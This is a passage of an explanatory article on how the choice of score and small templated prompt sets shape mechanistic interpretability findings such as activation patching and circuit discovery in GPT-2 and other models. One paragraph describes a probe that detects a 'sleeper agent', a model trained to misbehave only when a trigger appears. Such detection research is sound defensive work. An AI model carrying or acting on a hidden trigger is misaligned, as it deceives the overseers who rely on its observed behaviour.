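# How metric choice and small prompt sets make interpretability results fragile

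## What does an interpretability experiment measure, and on which prompts?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. In most of its experiments on language models, a researcher picks a behaviour, assembles prompts that call for it, reads or alters some of the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, and scores the result. The published conclusion is usually about the model, for example that 26 particular components carry out a task or that a certain layer holds some information. But the experiment only measures the average of one score over one set of prompts. The researcher chose both, so the conclusion might not hold with a different score or different prompts.

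### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, short numbers or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use) it computes a logit, a raw score for that token as the next piece of text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

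P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 1 for "the". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so "Mary" gets about 84 per cent of the probability, "John" 11 and "the" 4.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information already at a single position. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the embedded input plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. Because the contributions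 add up, a researcher can replace one head's output and then run the rest of the model. Any of these intermediate values is called an activation. A final matrix converts the last state of the stream into logits. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

### One prompt, three runs

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A model can solve the task by outputting the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, was 3.56. Its win rate, the share of prompts on which the correct name scored higher than the other, was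 99.3 per cent. The mean probability of the correct name was 49 per cent. All three metrics describe the same behaviour, but the model looks less capable when judged by mean probability alone than by win rate alone.

Activation patching can test which heads matter for the answer. It replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence above and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched sentence that calls for a different answer: "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where "John" is correct. Over 500 prompts, this swap cut the probability of the original answer from 0.48 to 0.03.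 In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again while the researcher overwrites the output of one head with the value saved from the clean run. If the model's output moves back towards "Mary", that head carries something the answer depends on.

To put a size on the effect, Zhang and Nanda compute

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John". With invented round numbers: if LD is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 with one head patched, that head has restored 2.1 points out of 7, an effect of 0.3. The researcher repeats this for all 144 heads and averages each head's effect over the prompts. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its average lay at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

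Activation patching can only find components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. The choice of prompts has also changed results on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, but all three when they replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones. Both experiments used the same model and were scored by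 logit difference.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Zhang and Nanda put clean values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising is the reverse, putting corrupted values into a clean run. If the model needs both components A and B to produce the answer, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the behaviour and corrupting one does no harm. Denoising therefore finds sufficient components and noising finds necessary ones, and in a real model the two lists can differ.

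Ablation is similar to patching but less precise. The researcher overwrites a component's activation so that it no longer carries information about the prompt, then checks whether the model does worse at the task. The new value can be zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's usual level and zero is an arbitrary departure from it. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence frame, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about who was who. Even with averages, ablation can mislead. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had been inactive took over the copying.

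### Circuits and probes

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads by hand, working backwards from the logits to the heads that feed them, then to the heads that feed those. They then tested its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance.

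Software now does most of this work. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the procedure that the common methods share:

1. For each connection e and each prompt x, compute an attribution score s(e; x), which measures how far the output moves when that connection is ablated.
2. Average s(e; x) over all the prompts, so that each connection has one number.
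3. Rank the connections and keep the smallest top group that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80 per cent or more, on prompts held back from the earlier steps.

Ablating connections one at a time is slow, because each needs its own run. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates every connection's score from gradients, at the cost of two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. For the test, Rai and colleagues define faithfulness as

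f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the ablated one.

The output score and the prompts are each used both to find the circuit and to test it. The score determines which connections rank high, and researchers then use the same score or a similar one to evaluate the resulting circuit. The prompts determine the average in step 2, and researchers then test the circuit on more prompts of the same kind. Rai and colleagues object to the averaging in particular because it assumes the model performs the same computation on every prompt, and the procedure returns a single circuit even if that assumption is false.

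A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input or of the model's state from activations at a chosen layer, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It only reads from the model, whereas patching and ablation intervene on it. Many probes amount to a single direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when its prompt contains a trigger. The probe was the difference between the model's mean activations on two sets of short texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99 per cent (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative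 one). A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend interventions to test whether it does.

### Where the prompts come from

Most of these studies generate their prompts from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots, rather than collecting them from natural text. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for IOI, of the form "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects. Each template also has a version with the first two names in the opposite order. That makes 9,900 ordered pairs of names in 30 frames, or 297,000 different prompts even if the place and object stay fixed. A set of 100,000 prompts therefore gives a great deal of evidence about differences between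 names, but its evidence about differences in phrasing is closer to what 15 examples would give.

Every word that Wang and colleagues put into a slot is exactly one token long, partly because patching and averaging go position by position, so the prompts have to line up. One-token answers are also easy to score from a single set of logits, though most of what people ask models to write is longer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent audit of GPT-2 small, gives the single-token answer as one of its reasons for using IOI, along with templates that vary along controlled dimensions and an existing literature to compare with. It reports 79.7 per cent accuracy on the task, well below the 99.3 per cent win rate reported in 2022. The gap could come from different sentences or from a stricter metric, such as top-1 accuracy, which requires the right name to outscore every other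 token in the vocabulary and not just the other name.

The token rule restricts other tasks more. For arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda drew numbers from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction but only from 1 to 23 for multiplication, because the model's tokenizer splits large integers into several tokens. Rai and colleagues ran their arithmetic experiments on only one of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B, because the tokenizers of the other two split most two- and three-digit numbers.

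Researchers usually also select prompts or tasks on which the model does well. Zhang and Nanda discarded the arithmetic prompts on which the model's top token was wrong. Rai and colleagues keep each model to tasks it does reasonably well, arguing that a circuit only makes sense for a behaviour the model reliably shows. I find no fault with this reasoning, but it means the resulting circuits describe how models succeed.

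 The filter is sensible, and it leaves the model's failures unexplained.

Prompt sets tend to shrink as models get newer and larger, because each run takes more compute. *A Implies B* (2024) studies how Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, solve a small logic puzzle. All the puzzles follow one template: two rules ("A or B implies C. D implies E."), three facts and a question, with random capital letters as the variables. The paper analyses only the first token of the model's answer, on the grounds that the most hidden reasoning has to happen there. Each experiment used 60 samples unless the text specifies otherwise, and some were repeated as a check. These experiments identified a circuit of 13 attention heads in the 9-billion-parameter model that kept 94 per cent of the logit difference.

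| Study | Task | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | IOI | 100,000 to measure the behaviour; more than 200 pairs per patching experiment |
| Zhang and Nanda | IOI | 500 |
| Zhang and Nanda | Factual recall ("The Eiffel Tower is in") | 145 pairs |
| Zhang and Nanda | Picking a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17") | 300 |
| Zhang and Nanda | Completing the documentation of a Python function | 200 |
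| Zhang and Nanda | Arithmetic | 200, less those answered wrongly |
| *A Implies B* | Logic puzzle | 60 per experiment; 400 to measure accuracy |
| Rai and colleagues | IOI and three other tasks, in 32 variants | 600 to find each circuit and 200 to test it |

Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a patching result holds for the distribution of prompts it was measured on and supports no statement about the model's behaviour elsewhere. A few hundred prompts can be enough if the effect is large and the prompts are similar. Every result of this kind depends on the choice of metric and the choice of prompts. The metric may be logit difference, probability, win rate or a measure over the whole vocabulary, and the same change inside the model can affect each of these differently. Choosing the prompts means deciding how many to use, how many templates they come from, and whether the answer is a single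 token.

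## How can one intervention look different in logit difference, probability and win rate?

An intervention on a language model shifts every logit in the vocabulary, some a lot and most very little. A score reduces those tens of thousands of shifts to one number, and different scores do this in different ways. Two researchers who use different scores can therefore run the same intervention on the same prompts, make no mistakes, and disagree about whether it helped.

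In the formulas below, c is the correct token and w is the wrong token the researcher chose to compare it with. P is the model's probability distribution before the intervention, and Q is the distribution after it.

| Score | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(c) − z(w) | any number |
| Probability of the answer | P(c) | 0 to 1 |
| Probability difference | P(c) − P(w) | −1 to 1 |
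| Win rate | share of prompts with z(c) > z(w) | 0 to 100% |
| Top-1 accuracy | share of prompts with z(c) > z(v) for every other token v | 0 to 100% |
| KL divergence | Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)), over every token v | 0 upwards |

Win rate and top-1 accuracy allow each prompt only a yes or a no. The other scores give each prompt a graded value, and researchers then average those values. A token that outscores the whole vocabulary also outscores its rival, so top-1 accuracy can never exceed win rate. (The judged win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one generated text to another, is a different measure altogether.)

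### Logit difference compares two answers and leaves out the rest

If S is the sum in the softmax formula, then log P(t) = z(t) − log S, so

log P(c) − log P(w) = (z(c) − log S) − (z(w) − log S) = z(c) − z(w).

The softmax's normalizing sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so logit differences are log-probability differences "in disguise", as *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) puts it. A logit difference of 3 means that the correct token is e³, or about 20, times as probable as its rival. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on IOI corresponds to a typical ratio of about 35 to 1.

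The logit difference also cancels out any effect that raises both answers' logits equally. Suppose the logits are 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 4 for "the", and an attention head adds 2 to every name. The probability of "Mary" rises from 0.26 to 0.67, but the logit difference stays at 2. Zhang and Nanda count this as a strength, because an IOI circuit is supposed to explain how the model chooses the right name, and this head only helps it produce a name at all. But the logit difference would be a poor metric for a researcher studying why the model answers with a name, because it would miss this head's effect.

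Logit difference is also close to being a sum of separate contributions. Call the component outputs that add up to the residual stream r₁, r₂ and so on. If u(t) is the row of the final matrix belonging to token t then, leaving aside a constant,

z(c) − z(w) = Σ (u(c) − u(w)) · rᵢ / σ,

where σ comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream just before the final matrix. With σ fixed, every component has its own share of the total. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always takes 1 off the logit of any name that occurs twice. On IOI it is worth +1 in logit difference on every prompt. Its worth in probability depends on where all the other components have left the model.

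The sum is only approximate. The scale σ depends on the whole stream, which is why Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, set layer normalisation aside when they treat logits as additive. Components also read one another's outputs, so changing one changes what later ones do. *Forbidden Facts* gives some idea of the error. The paper studies Llama-2 chat models under instructions to complete a factual sentence without using the correct word. Its patches changed what each component contributed to the final sum and gave no other component a chance to react. Even so, the separate effects added up to less than the effect of patching the same components together, although the gap was small when only a few components were involved. (The score was log-odds, a close relative of logit difference that comes up below.)

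The researcher also has to choose the rival answer, and that choice can change the sign of the logit difference. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compares two answers at every layer of a model. When the question was about a capital and the rival was the state's or country's biggest city, such as Chicago against Springfield for Illinois, a mid-sized model ranked the wrong city higher in its middle layers and the capital higher later. When the rival was a less tempting city, such as Marseilles against Paris, the same model ranked the capital higher throughout. The two groups contain different places, so the contrast isn't purely due to the rival, but a logit difference against a weak rival can miss another wrong answer that the model ranks above the right one.

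When a task has several wrong answers, researchers often average their logits. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, ask models how many times a letter occurs in a word, and subtract the mean logit of the two most probable wrong counts from the logit of the correct count. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence labels. A positive score shows only that the correct token's logit is higher than the average of the alternatives. If the correct count has a logit of 5 and the two wrong counts have logits of 6 and 1, the score is +1.5 even though the model answers wrongly.

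In other tasks, the same answer can be written in several ways. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral judgements, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for their four opposites, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. This keeps capitalization from changing the result.

### When the wrong answer gets worse

The logit difference can grow because the correct answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the second case is a particular risk when patching clean activations into a corrupted run. The model starts out confident in the wrong answer, because it is the correct completion of the corrupted prompt. A patch that only damages the model, making its output more uniform, therefore lowers the wrong answer's logit the most and increases the logit difference.

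Suppose, as before, that the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted one, and that a patch damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5, which suggests that the patch restored half of the behaviour. The probability of "Mary" would not mislead in this way, because a model that spreads its probability over 50,000 tokens gives almost none to any one name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately, which takes no extra computation.

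A drop in a wrong answer's logit is not always a sign of damage, though. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options in a multiple-choice question. Its stated reason is that some components support the correct answer by pushing the wrong ones down, and a score based on the correct logit alone would miss them. The logit difference alone does not distinguish this useful suppression from breakage, so researchers also need to check the separate logits.

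### Probability is flat at both ends

The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is

dP/dz = P(1 − P).

The rate at which a token's probability P changes with its logit is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises 99 per cent only to 99.6 per cent and 1 per cent only to 2.7 per cent.

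*Forbidden Facts* uses a more extreme case. Raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, with all other logits unchanged. That is more than two and a half times GPT-2 small's average logit difference in favour of the right name on IOI, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. Log-probability is more sensitive when the token is unlikely. A fall from 1 to 0.0001 per cent lowers both the logit and the log-probability by about 9.2.

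The paper therefore uses log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is 4.60 at 99 per cent and 13.82 at 99.9999. Adding any amount to a token's logit adds exactly that amount to its log-odds, wherever the token started. Log-odds is in effect a logit difference in which the rival is the whole of the remaining vocabulary:

log(P(c) / (1 − P(c))) = z(c) − log Σ exp z(v), summed over every v except c.

It needs no chosen rival, but it also loses the cancellation that made logit difference specific to one decision.

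Many experiments take place in the flat part of the curve. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59 per cent of the benchmark examples, and shifts in probability there were too small to be useful. Probability, unlike a logit, also has a floor, which matters for components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so a harmful head can lower that average by at most 0.03, while a helpful head can raise it by up to 0.97.

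Researchers can also add a floor themselves. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, clips the normalised patching effect to the range from 0 to 1, because the paper's statistical guarantees require a bounded score. A head with a negative effect then scores 0, the same as a head with no effect.

Probability is still useful because readers can interpret it without knowing about logits, and it takes the whole vocabulary into account. Wiegreffe and colleagues plot both logits and probabilities when they study multiple-choice answers. The probabilities show where the answer stands among all tokens, which affects what the model will write. They also allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales, and they distinguish a boost to one answer from a general rise in every logit. Datta and colleagues also use both measures. They rank components by logit difference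 because, they argue, a token's probability collapses quickly once it drops out of the top few and is a noisy measure of recovery. They then use the difference in probability between the model's actual answer and the correct one to show how much the output layer suppresses the correct count.

Probability difference is convenient when more than one token is correct. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", any two-digit ending above 17 is correct. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list probability difference as the standard score for this task, calculated as the total probability of the endings above 17 minus the total for the rest. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still uses it for such tasks. The paper also reports it when the probability given to the candidate answers varies a lot between prompts, because a score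 between −1 and 1 is easier to compare across them.

### One prompt on which the scores disagree

In an example with one prompt and a vocabulary of three tokens, the correct token has a logit of 5, its rival has 4, and a third token has 4.9. An intervention lowers the correct token's logit to 4 and its rival's to 1, and leaves the third at 4.9.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 3 |
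| Probability of the correct token | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Probability difference | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Correct token beats its rival | yes | yes |
| Correct token is top of the vocabulary | yes | no |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.36 |

The logit difference triples because the rival token's logit fell by 3 and the correct token's fell by only 1. The correct token's probability drops by more than a third, and the third token, whose logit did not change, becomes the most likely at 0.70. The model would now write a word that neither the logit difference nor the win rate takes into account.

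Probability difference hardly changes, for a reason that a little algebra brings out. If LD is the logit difference, then

P(c) − P(w) = (P(c) + P(w)) × (e^LD − 1) / (e^LD + 1).

The two answers' combined probability halves, from 0.60 to 0.30. The fraction on the right, which depends only on the logit difference, nearly doubles, from 0.46 to 0.91. These two large changes almost cancel, so the score shows almost no effect.

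These logits are invented, but the same thing can happen in real models. On IOI, GPT-2 small gives the correct name only about half of the probability, and usually gives the other name far less. Most of the rest must therefore go to tokens that are neither name, and an intervention can move probability to or from those tokens without changing the logit difference.

### Five prompts on which the mean and the win rate disagree

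Averaging over prompts brings in a separate problem, which has nothing to do with third tokens. Here are the logit differences on five prompts before and after some intervention:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −3.0 | −0.4 | 80% |
| After | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 20% |

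The intervention moved the mean logit difference from favoring the wrong answer to favoring the right one, but it cut the win rate from four prompts in five to one in five. The mean rose because prompt 5 gained 6.0 while the other four prompts lost a total of 1.5. The win rate fell because it depends only on whether each prompt's logit difference is above zero, and four prompts dropped below zero while only prompt 5 rose above it.

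The mean logit difference and the win rate are both correct summaries. If the two answers were already about equally likely on the first four prompts, the large change on prompt 5 is more interesting. If prompt 5 is unusual, perhaps because one of its names is also a common word, the win rate better describes what the intervention usually does. Switching to probability doesn't settle which summary to prefer. If the two answers were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the mean probability of the correct one would rise from 0.46 to 0.57, like the mean logit difference. But the median logit difference falls from 0.2 to −0.1, like the win rate. With five prompts it is easy to print all the values, and with 500 a histogram can show them.

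Published results contain milder versions of this. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report both the mean logit difference and how many answers changed in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. When they patched a sentiment circuit in GPT-2 small at the adjective and verb of a toy film review, the logit difference dropped by 75 per cent and 97 per cent of the answers flipped. In a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, they removed the sentiment direction from every token of real film reviews. The logit difference dropped by 71 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 100 to 62 per cent.

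The likely explanation is that a logit difference of zero, where the two answers tie, falls at a different point on each scale. Patching pulls the model towards the opposite answer. If the drop is measured as a share of the distance between the two answers, the tie comes at about 50 per cent, and a 75 per cent drop goes well past it. Ablation only removes information, so the tie comes at 100 per cent, and a 71 per cent drop leaves the typical review on the right side. A percentage change in logit difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a change would flip the model's answer.

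### KL divergence measures any change, in any direction

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the original. It requires neither a correct answer nor a rival token, so it suits any next-token task. It is also never negative, which Conmy and colleagues value because a circuit running on its own can have a larger logit difference than the full model. This happens easily when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the correct answer. Under KL divergence, a logit difference that is too large counts as an error, just as one that is too small does. Conmy and colleagues judged it the least flawed score they had tried, though it did poorly on one of their tasks, completing Python documentation.

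The drawback is that KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the task, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. If an intervention on an IOI prompt makes the model more likely to write "the" instead of "his", the divergence grows.

The divergence also doesn't show whether an intervention helped or hurt, so the 0.36 in the three-token example could equally belong to one that helped. For patching, Zhang and Nanda address this by measuring how much closer the patched run is to the clean output than the corrupted run is, using the reduction in divergence as the effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, measures the patched output's divergence from each of two reference runs and subtracts one from the other. The sign of the difference shows which run the patched output resembles more. The results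 differed only marginally from those with logit difference, and the study kept logit difference as its main score.

When a model is nearly certain of its answer, KL divergence is almost as insensitive as probability. If an intervention raises the answer's probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent and scales the other tokens' probabilities down in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.08. The reverse change gives 0.01. Both values are small, although the logit difference changes by 9.2 in each case.

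### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing a metric to suit the stage of the research. For exploratory patching, where a researcher tests components one at a time to find out which ones matter, they recommend a continuous metric that is roughly linear in the logits. Most behaviours depend on many components, and such a metric gives each one partial credit.

With a yes-or-no score, a head's measured effect can depend on which other heads have already been restored. Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is −1 and restoring each of four heads adds 0.4. Restoring any one of them alone raises the logit difference to −0.6, so the wrong answer still has the higher logit and all four heads appear irrelevant. If two are already restored, restoring a third raises the logit difference from −0.2 to +0.2, and the score attributes the entire change to that head.

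Heimersheim and Nanda also plot several scores for one experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15 and does not reflect changes at other layers. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly but the probability rises sharply, and the probability levels off after layer 18. Someone who saw only the rank would put the decisive step about two layers earlier than someone who saw only the probability.

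In confirmatory patching, the researcher already has a circuit and tests it by overwriting many components at once. The question is close to a yes or no, and Heimersheim and Nanda think discrete scores can suit it, because whether the model answers correctly is in some sense what the researcher wants to know. The choice of score should also matter less, since they expect all the scores to agree about a circuit that works.

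Their general advice is to compute many scores every time, because computing a score takes very little compute compared with running the model, and agreement among several scores is stronger evidence than any single score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* applies a version of this advice by reporting both the logit difference and the share of trials on which the model's top token changes.

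When the scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most. That is sensible for tracing how a model chooses between two given answers, but not for supporting a claim about what the model writes. If a circuit running alone produced the altered logits in the three-token example, it would score well on logit difference and win rate but still output the wrong word.

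## When has changing the score changed which parts of a model look important?

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda ran the first systematic test of this question. They patched the same activations in the same models, scored the results by logit difference, probability and KL divergence, and compared which components looked important under each score. They also varied how they corrupted the prompt, and found that the effect of changing the score depended on the corruption method.

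One of Zhang and Nanda's corruptions swaps a key word for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The other adds random noise to the key word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. The noise is large, at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Unlike a swapped prompt, a noised prompt has no answer of its own, so they computed its logit difference between the original answer and the swapped prompt's answer.

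### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed that language models recall facts mainly in their early-middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject (such as the end of "Eiffel Tower"). They corrupted their prompts with noise and scored the patches by probability. Zhang and Nanda revisited the claim in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 145 pairs of factual prompts. At each token position they restored the MLP outputs in blocks of five neighbouring layers, then added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the total for the last subject token divided by the total for the middle subject tokens.

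| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, probability makes the last token look more than four times as important as the middle ones, while logit difference makes them look almost equal. With noise, logit difference gives the middle tokens the larger total, which reverses the order. Zhang and Nanda found the same gap between the scores with other block sizes and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

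The shape of the probability curve probably accounts for much of this. If the answer has a probability of 1 per cent in the corrupted run, a patch that adds 2 to its logit raises that to 7 per cent, and a patch that adds 4 raises it to 36 per cent. The second patch has twice the effect on the logit but increases the probability by almost six times as much, so a position with a somewhat larger effect on the logit looks dominant when scored by probability. If the answer starts at 13 per cent, the same two patches raise it to 52 and 89 per cent, and the second increase is only about twice the first. This is consistent with the smaller gap between the scores under noise, if noise leaves the answer more probable than a swap does.

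The fact also looked more localised when the subject was corrupted with noise instead of swapped for another, and when layers were restored in blocks instead of one by one. Whichever score Zhang and Nanda used, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects. With Meng and colleagues' settings (noise, scored by probability), restoring three, five or ten layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Single layers showed only a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda do not call the original result an illusion, and noise does not always make results look more localised. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

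### A harmful head just above the floor

The IOI circuit contains two "negative name movers", heads that lower the logit of the correct name. These are 10.7 and 11.10, numbered by layer, then head, both counted from zero. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, and listed the heads whose effects stood out.

| Corruption | Score | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
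|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

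With swapped names the three scores agree on everything except head 11.10, which is missing when the score is probability. The reason is arithmetic:

1. The original answer starts at a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head's effect can be lower than −0.03.
2. Over all heads, the effects have a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015. A head counts as harmful if it lies two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027 or lower.
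3. To reach that line, a head has to cut the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.003, a fall of nine-tenths.
4. Head 11.10 has an effect of −0.022. It cuts the probability to 0.008, a fall of almost three-quarters, and still misses the line.

This problem doesn't affect helpful heads. If every prompt behaved like the average one, head 11.10 would lower the answer's log-odds by about 1.3. A head that raised them by the same amount would increase the probability from 0.03 to about 0.11. That effect of 0.08 is more than twice the threshold for counting as helpful. Noise leaves the answer's probability at 0.13, so it has more room to fall, and under noise Zhang and Nanda found both harmful heads even when they used probability as the metric.

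Zhang and Nanda then ran a cleaner test by replacing all three names with unrelated ones, so that "John and Mary [...] John" became "Alice and Bob [...] Carol". The original answer then had a probability of only 0.0005, so no head could lower it by more than that. They could not detect either harmful head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

KL divergence has no floor of this kind, but it can also miss harmful heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the two names in the opening clause with random ones, they found all three name movers and both harmful heads using logit difference, but only the three name movers using KL divergence. Using probability, they found only one name mover, head 9.9, so this time the choice of score hid helpful heads as well.

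The error on head 0.10 seems to come more from the corruption than from the score. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task by signalling that a name has occurred twice, yet under noise it was classed as harmful with both probability and KL divergence. Its effect was also negative with logit difference, but too small to count as a detection. On clean prompts the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but after noise they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. Noise seems to break the mechanism that the experiment is meant to trace, and changing the score would not fix that.

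### Strong components survive a change of score, weaker ones often don't

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. When they corrupted prompts by swapping words, they found seven important combinations of head and token position using logit difference, three using KL divergence and two using probability. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, at the last position, appeared under every score and both corruptions, usually with the largest effects. Earlier work had found that these two heads carry the answer to the output. A researcher could have found these main heads with any of the scores, but the number of other parts of the circuit they found would have depended on the score.

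The task of picking a later year gave a similar result with swapped years. Three heads were helpful by probability, the same three and one more by KL divergence, and those four and a fifth by logit difference. With noise, the lists diverged, and head 6.1 was harmful by logit difference but helpful by the other two scores.

The logit difference for this task could contribute to such disagreements because it is the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum of the logits of all earlier ones, and the two groups are rarely the same size. For a year ending in 45, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so a head that added 1 to the logit of every two-digit number would raise the score by 9 without favouring later years. Logit difference normally cancels such a general boost, which was one of the arguments for it. Using the difference between the two groups' average logits, instead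 of their sums, would restore the cancellation.

A score can also create a peak by division. For arithmetic problems, Stolfo and colleagues had devised a score in 2023 that averages two relative changes. The first is

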